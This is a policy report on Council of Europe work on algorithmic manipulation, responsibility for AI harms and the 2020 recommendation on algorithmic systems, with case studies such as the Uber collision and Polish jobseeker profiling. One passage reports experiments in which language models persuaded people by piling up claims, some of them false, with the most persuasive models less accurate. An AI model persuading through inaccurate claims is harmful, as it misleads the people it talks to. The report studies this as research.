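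When the experts began their work, the best-known evidence that a platform could affect an election was an experiment that the 2017 study had already described. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided the American adults who used Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Roughly 611,000 saw the same message without the friends, and 613,000 saw no message. None of them knew they were taking part, as National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* pointed out.

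The researchers then checked public voting records for about 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message increased turnout by 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends, a total of about 0.4% of the roughly 82 million votes cast. Turnout rose again when researchers repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election.

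This is strong evidence that a platform can change what people do without their noticing, but much weaker evidence of manipulation in the ministers' sense. Nobody built a psychological profile, everyone in a group received the same kind of message, and the message favoured no candidate. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whose account the study cited, had described how a company could use the same tool for partisan ends by showing it only to people likely to vote for the company's preferred candidate. The company would need to predict well how people vote, but would not need any special insight into their minds.

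The Cambridge Analytica case turned out to be weaker evidence of manipulation than its reputation suggested. In a footnote, the Council of Europe study had relayed a Guardian article of May 2017, which argued that some 600,000 votes, targeted by a firm with a background in psychological warfare, had decided the Brexit referendum. After a long investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported in October 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. She also found that its methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology, and that some of its own staff doubted their accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the company had used deception to collect Facebook data for profiling voters. Neither authority measured whether the advertisements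 changed anyone's vote.

### What later experiments found about personalisation

Experiments with language models have since tested persuasion much more directly. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts published one in 2024 with 8,587 participants. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote messages on four political issues, some of them tailored to demographic and political details that the reader had just supplied. The tailored messages raised support for the position by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, but chance could easily explain the difference.

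Other experiments found more of an effect. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that messages ChatGPT matched to a person's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones, based on studies with 1,788 people in total. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education, politics and a few other details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate with a human who didn't have those details. When GPT-4 didn't have them either, its advantage was not statistically significant.

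By far the largest test, which Hackenburg and other colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, covered 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more so. The models persuaded people mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same month that, before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

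So the ministers were right that machines would become able to change political opinions, but they probably expected too much of profiling. These experiments are an imperfect test, because volunteers who have agreed to read a message pay more attention than people scrolling past an advertisement, and a few answers on a form are a poor substitute for years of tracking. Still, the strongest effects came from open argument, which is hardly subliminal. Some of it was false, so deception, the missing mark, looks like the most important one.

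### Objections and replies

One objection to the declaration is that governments can't legislate against manipulation without knowing what it is. The ministers acknowledged this problem by asking for public debates, and other areas of law manage with open terms. European consumer law, for example, forbids "unfair" commercial practices, and courts decide case by case what that means. This is a reasonable answer for measure (c), but not for measure (d), which calls for legal guarantees whether or not the debates have settled what counts as manipulation.

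The declaration is not binding, but it came much sooner than the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature only in 2024. *Council of Europe Adopts Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Personal Autonomy*, from the human rights law centre CGLJ, called the declaration the first of its kind. It also made the declaration sound firmer than it is by saying that states should "specifically legislate" against illegitimate interference. The *Joint Report on Digital Technologies and Elections* (2019), from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, repeats the passage on elections at length. But the Venice Commission wrote that report with the directorate that had served MSI-AUT, so this was hardly independent use of the declaration.

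The most serious objection to the declaration is that nobody can know the effects are grave if little research on them exists. The ministers wrote that the effects "remain underexplored but cannot be underestimated", and ended by calling the same concern "possibly underestimated". The Council of Europe's press statement, *Algorithmic processes risk being used to manipulate social and political behaviours*, left out the admission that the effects were understudied.

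*Responsibility and AI* (Yeung, 2019), the committee's own study, offered two possible replies. One is that harm can be large in total but so small for each person that nobody complains, so the absence of complaints proves little. The Facebook experiment fits this well, because no user could have noticed a rise of 0.39 points. The possibility of such unnoticed harm is a good reason to fund research and give researchers access to platforms' data, but not to assume what they will find. The other is that systematic profiling and manipulation can treat people as objects rather than as moral subjects. On that view, the party in the burglary case wrongs the anxious voter even if her vote doesn't change. Small effects in experiments don't weaken this argument, but it depends even more on a clear idea of what manipulation is.

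### The line in EU law

The European Union later banned manipulation by AI systems only where it is harmful or likely to be. Article 5 of its AI Act of 2024 prohibits marketing or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August of that year companies have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

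The Act covers deception, which the ministers had not listed, but it would probably not stop the burglary film. An anxious temperament is not one of the protected vulnerabilities, and a regulator would struggle to show that a changed vote significantly harms anyone. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to stopping it. The regulation bans campaigns from targeting people online using profiles based on sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. A prediction that someone has an anxiety disorder would probably count as health data, but a guess that they tend to worry might not.

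## How responsibility was studied and the 2020 recommendation drafted

In the 2019 declaration, the ministers warned of harm from algorithms without settling who should be responsible for it. MSI-AUT had assigned that question to Karen Yeung at its first meeting, and her study, *Responsibility and AI*, came out in September 2019. Yeung drew mainly on law and moral philosophy. She took her legal models from the Anglo-American systems, in which she had trained, and did not claim they were typical of Europe.

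Her analysis distinguishes tangible harm to health, property or the environment from violations of human rights, though an AI system may cause both. A filter that wrongly deletes a news photograph, for example, interferes with freedom of expression even though it injures nobody.

### Why nobody seems to be to blame

Philosophers use the term "many hands" for the problem of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a harm. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described it for computing in 1996. A bank's lending software might wrongly reject a customer, for example. One team chose what the software should optimise, another wrote the algorithm, an outside firm sold the data, hired workers labelled it, and the bank decided how far its staff should rely on the result. A later update may have changed how the parts behave together. Everyone involved influenced the refusal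 but no one caused it alone, so each can blame the others.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machine learning opens a "responsibility gap". Programmers cannot tell from a neural network's numerical weights what it has learned, and a system that keeps learning while in use has to make some errors to improve. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for the acts of a machine they could not control.

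Yeung gave much the same answer to both arguments. Both assume that people are responsible only for what they freely chose, so they consider only the person who acted, while the law also considers the person who was hurt. Courts have long dealt with accidents involving several defendants, and a victim can often get compensation before the defendants have settled their shares. For human rights violations, she went further and called responsibility "strict", meaning that nobody has to prove fault. Her example was Facebook's removal in 2016 of the famous photograph of a Vietnamese girl. Where national law obliges companies to respect human rights, Facebook would be responsible even if software removed the picture and no designer had foreseen that it would.

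That condition matters a great deal because the Convention applies to companies only through national law. The Convention is also less strict than the study suggests, since it allows necessary restrictions on expression and private life. And when the Court decides whether a state adequately protected someone from a private party, it considers what the authorities could reasonably have done, which is close to a test of fault.

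### Four models and a fatal collision

Yeung compared four models of legal responsibility for tangible harm. She tested two of them on a March 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Under the intention or culpability model, the core of criminal law, a prosecutor must show that the accused acted voluntarily and knew the relevant facts. The model can hold someone who uses AI to commit fraud responsible, but not software, which has no intentions in the legal sense, or engineers who meant no harm.

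People can be negligent without knowing of a risk if they fail to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. But what counts as foreseeable depends on how the risk is described, and logic alone doesn't determine which description is right. Uber's engineers could hardly have foreseen that the car would mistake a woman with shopping bags on her handlebars for another vehicle, but they could easily have foreseen that it would misjudge some oddly shaped object and that someone might die.

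Under strict responsibility, a party is responsible for harm even if it took care. European product law, for example, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products. The parties can still dispute whether a product was defective. Uber could argue that the car worked as designed, and Herzberg's family could argue that it was unfit for the road. The last model, mandatory insurance, pays victims without anyone having to establish who was at fault, which helps if the company has gone bankrupt or the system is still in use after its makers are gone.

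Yeung concluded that none of the four is self-evidently right. Each strikes a different balance between people's freedom to act and other people's safety, so societies have to choose, and she wanted states to do so openly and democratically. She put more weight on prevention, because violations can spread quickly without causing the visible damage that leads to lawsuits. She asked for research on technical safeguards and auditing, and for independent authorities with the power to investigate and punish. She thought voluntary ethics codes could not replace such authorities, because the codes usually lack enforcement.

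The aftermath of the collision supports one of her warnings. She had written that people placed "in the loop" can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system they only partly control. In November 2019 American safety investigators reported that Uber's software had not been built to expect pedestrians outside crossings, which makes the narrow description of the risk hard to defend. Yet prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had not designed the software, though she bore some of the blame because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

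### Four versions of the recommendation

While Yeung wrote, the other experts drafted rules for prevention. The Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018) is dated 12 November. The Council published a revised draft, dated 26 June 2019, the following month with its *Invitation to comment by 19 August 2019* (2019). The CDMSI's delegations received the experts' final draft, *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, on 5 November 2019. The ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) on 8 April 2020.

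The 2018 draft did not properly define its subject. Later versions defined algorithmic systems as "applications that, often using mathematical optimisation techniques, perform one or more tasks". These tasks include gathering, sorting, classifying and inferring data, and selecting, prioritising, recommending and deciding. Because the definition includes the word "often", aSystem that doesn't use such techniques, such as a plain points table, can qualify. *AI Update* (2020), published on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, noted that the definition includes AI but is not limited to it.

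CAHAI, the later committee on AI, adopted this definition in its 2020 feasibility study. The wording differs slightly in the October version from the Council of Europe, perhaps because someone translated it back from French. The original phrase "adaptive services at scale and in real time" became "scalable, real-time services".

The adopted guidelines set out obligations for states and responsibilities for companies. Governments should legislate, supervise and provide remedies. Companies should check their own systems, make sure customers can reach human reviewers and publish figures on complaints. Six of the standards for states also apply to companies, whether or not their government has legislated. One of these, which Facebook's 2010 voting experiment would not have met, is that anyone planning an experiment likely to have significant effects on human rights should first assess those effects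 and obtain the participants' consent.

The table follows five provisions through the versions.

| Subject | Draft, November 2018 | Experts' final draft, November 2019 | Adopted text, April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding from machines | a "right to obfuscation", as a valid form of expression | making oneself "illegible to automation" is valid, subject to necessary and proportionate exceptions in law | the same protection, now "including through obfuscation", subject to necessary restrictions in law |
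| Openness | "public money, public code" for public services | transparency as high as possible and proportionate to the severity of the impact | the same, with labels or seals for systems added |
| Threshold for duties | no general threshold | uses with minimal potential for harm to individuals trigger no duties, though collective effects may | any potential adverse impact engages duties |
| Contesting a decision | a right to have it remade and justified without algorithms | a hearing, "actual review" and the possibility of a non-automated decision | a hearing, "a thorough review" and the possibility of a non-automated decision |
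| Refusing a system | a possibility, if the harm seems too grave | risk management should require refusal in certain cases | states should require refusal in the same cases |

Obfuscation means adding misleading information to frustrate surveillance, such as by using a browser extension that sends out fake searches. In 2018 the experts took their definition almost word for word from a book by Finn Brunton and Nissenbaum. An unqualified right to obfuscate might have protected a person who gave false answers to a benefits office. The later wording lets parliaments forbid that, so the qualification was sensible. The word "obfuscation" returned in 2020, but this changed little.

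The 2018 draft would have made all relevant publicly funded technology open source, in line with the free software campaign slogan "Public money, public code". The ministers settled for less openness, but their version also covers private companies' systems, and they did not want trade secrets to stand in the way. If the 2017 study was right that source code often explains little, dropping the open source provision matters less than it seems.

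The change to the threshold clearly benefited the people affected. Under the experts' final draft, an operator could have argued that the guidelines did not cover its system because the system had only a minimal effect on any individual. The ministers ruled out that argument. They also deleted the definition of "significant human rights impact" but kept the word "significant" in several provisions, including those on experiments and impact assessments, where it is now undefined.

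Every version kept the right to contest a decision, and none lets anyone waive it. The provision on refusal became firmer. By 2019 the experts had specified two grounds for refusal, a high risk of irreversible damage and opacity that makes human oversight impractical. The ministers then specified that member states should act. The provision still doesn't oblige them to, and a government that wants a system will rarely admit that nobody can oversee it.

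Two other provisions were lost during drafting. The experts' final draft said states should not buy a system if trade secrets prevented a meaningful impact assessment. The adopted text says that trade secrets "should not inhibit" the assessment, but omits the instruction not to buy. The 2018 draft also stated that nobody should escape liability for harm "by invoking the co-responsibility of others", which directly addressed the problem of many hands. That statement was already missing from the experts' final draft. The ministers instead asked for a clear distribution of responsibility and for research into "responsibility gaps", without choosing among Yeung's models.

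### The opinion of the Convention 108 committee

On 21 November 2019 the committee responsible for the data protection treaty commented on the experts' final draft. The Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019) welcomes the work and then raises objections, several of which match changes in the adopted text:

- The committee suggested consulting each sector separately, and the ministers added consultation "at sector level where appropriate".
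- It warned of data that loses its context, and the ministers added "decontextualised use" to the risks that states should assess.
- It pointed out that a company's own employees can threaten data security, and the ministers added "their own staff" to a provision that had mentioned only third parties.
- It objected that the experts had tied the choice to give or revoke consent to systems with potentially significant impacts. Readers could infer that other systems were exempt, which would be wrong in law. The ministers deleted the condition.

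These matches do not prove that the opinion caused the changes. For example, the ministers' decision to drop the general threshold could also explain the deletion in the consent provision.

The committee did not get what it wanted on other points. It wanted the text to reflect that consent is only one lawful basis for processing personal data. The 2018 draft had mentioned "another legitimate basis laid down by law", but the experts later cut the phrase and the ministers did not restore it. The committee also doubted that tests always need diverse samples, since some systems serve only one group, but the provision on diverse samples stayed.

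The most important disagreement was over human rights impact assessments. The experts proposed making them mandatory only for high-risk systems. The committee said this was narrower than the modernised Convention 108, under which anyone in charge of processing personal data must examine its likely impact beforehand, whatever the level of risk. The ministers wanted assessments for all systems with potentially significant effects, but kept them mandatory only for high-risk ones. The committee's position was not quite consistent, because it also questioned whether such assessments suit small-scale uses.

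### Responses from campaigners and industry

Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* (2019) welcomed the experts' final draft "with great enthusiasm" and urged governments to adopt the strongest possible text. In August, the digital rights group and the Wikimedia Foundation had asked for an explicit mention of freedom of assembly, mandatory impact assessments for public authorities and review by an independent expert body. The final draft mentions freedom of assembly. It also requires impact assessments and their submission to independent experts, but only for high-risk systems.

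ECNL, which promotes the rights of non-profit organisations, listed passages of the adopted text that it said incorporated its suggestions. Two of these passages, on consulting vulnerable groups and on regular testing, appear in almost the same words in the experts' final draft, so any influence ECNL had on them came before the CDMSI's review. The 2018 draft already required regular testing of data for bias and privacy leaks.

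Industry's views are harder to trace. The law firm's summary explains the draft but does not show what companies wanted changed. Governments' views appear mainly in the edits between November and April, which softened the rule on trade secrets and widened the range of systems covered.

### The Polish system for profiling the unemployed

An example from the 2017 study shows how the adopted procedure would work. In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk went through 24 questions on matters such as age, sex, education and disability, and a program turned the answers into points. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which offered the least help. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case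 in a hundred.

The program did not learn from data, so it was hardly "adaptive", but it did perform one of the listed tasks, classifying people. It would also count as high-risk, because the state used it to deliver a public service and people who refused profiling could lose their registration as unemployed.

The labour ministry would have had to assess the program's impact on human rights before buying it, during development and at regular intervals afterwards. It would have recorded the program's legal ground, purpose, accuracy, side effects and scale, and estimated how severe, widespread and likely any violations were. It should also have compared the program with alternatives, such as letting clerks decide alone. Examining the legal ground carefully might have exposed the flaw that later led to the system's end.

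In an independent review, outside experts would have examined the assessment, and the public could have read it. This would have helped only if the ministry had listened. Poland's data protection authority criticised profiling early on, but the ministry went ahead. In their text, the ministers call for effective follow-up but give reviewers no veto.

The ministry kept the scoring secret, partly because it feared people would tailor their answers, and Panoptykon had to go to court to get it. Under the recommendation, each person should receive a readable explanation of the system's rationale and reasoning. The recommendation has no exception to prevent such tailoring, although a government could try to argue that secrecy is an "appropriate" level of transparency.

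Someone in the third profile had no proper way to appeal. The recommendation would entitle them to a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision. Thoroughness matters because a clerk was already involved in every case and almost always accepted the computer's answer.

If the assessment had found significant risks that nobody could mitigate, no public authority should have used the program. If the risks had come to light later, the ministry should have suspended the program until it had dealt with them. The weakness is that the ministry would largely have been judging its own project.

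Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling system, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that parliament, rather than a minister, had to determine which personal data the job centres could use. The ruling led the government to abolish profiling in 2019, before the ministers adopted the recommendation. The Tribunal did not decide whether the scoring was fair, which an impact assessment would have had to cover.

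### Implementation since 2020

Little is known about what states have done with the recommendation. Its ninth point recommends that they review their measures regularly and report on them at home and within the Committee of Ministers, but it sets no deadline or format and names no body to check the reports. Where national practice resembles the guidelines, it is usually hard to tell whether the guidelines influenced it.

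The Netherlands has come fairly close. In 2021 its interior ministry published a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, which researchers at Utrecht University had developed. In 2022 the lower house of parliament called for public bodies to be required to use it before letting algorithms evaluate people or make decisions about them, and that December the government opened a public register of algorithms. But the Dutch had a strong reason of their own to act, because their tax authority had caused a scandal by wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring system.

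The Convention 108 committee had complained that the experts' draft offered no method for carrying out impact assessments. In November 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted one, called HUDERIA, though states don't have to use it. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use many kinds of high-risk AI system.

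Austria had a closer parallel to the Polish case, an employment service plan to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. In August 2020, four months after the ministers adopted the recommendation, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system under data protection law, which it had the power to enforce. A court lifted the ban that December, and the litigation continued for years.
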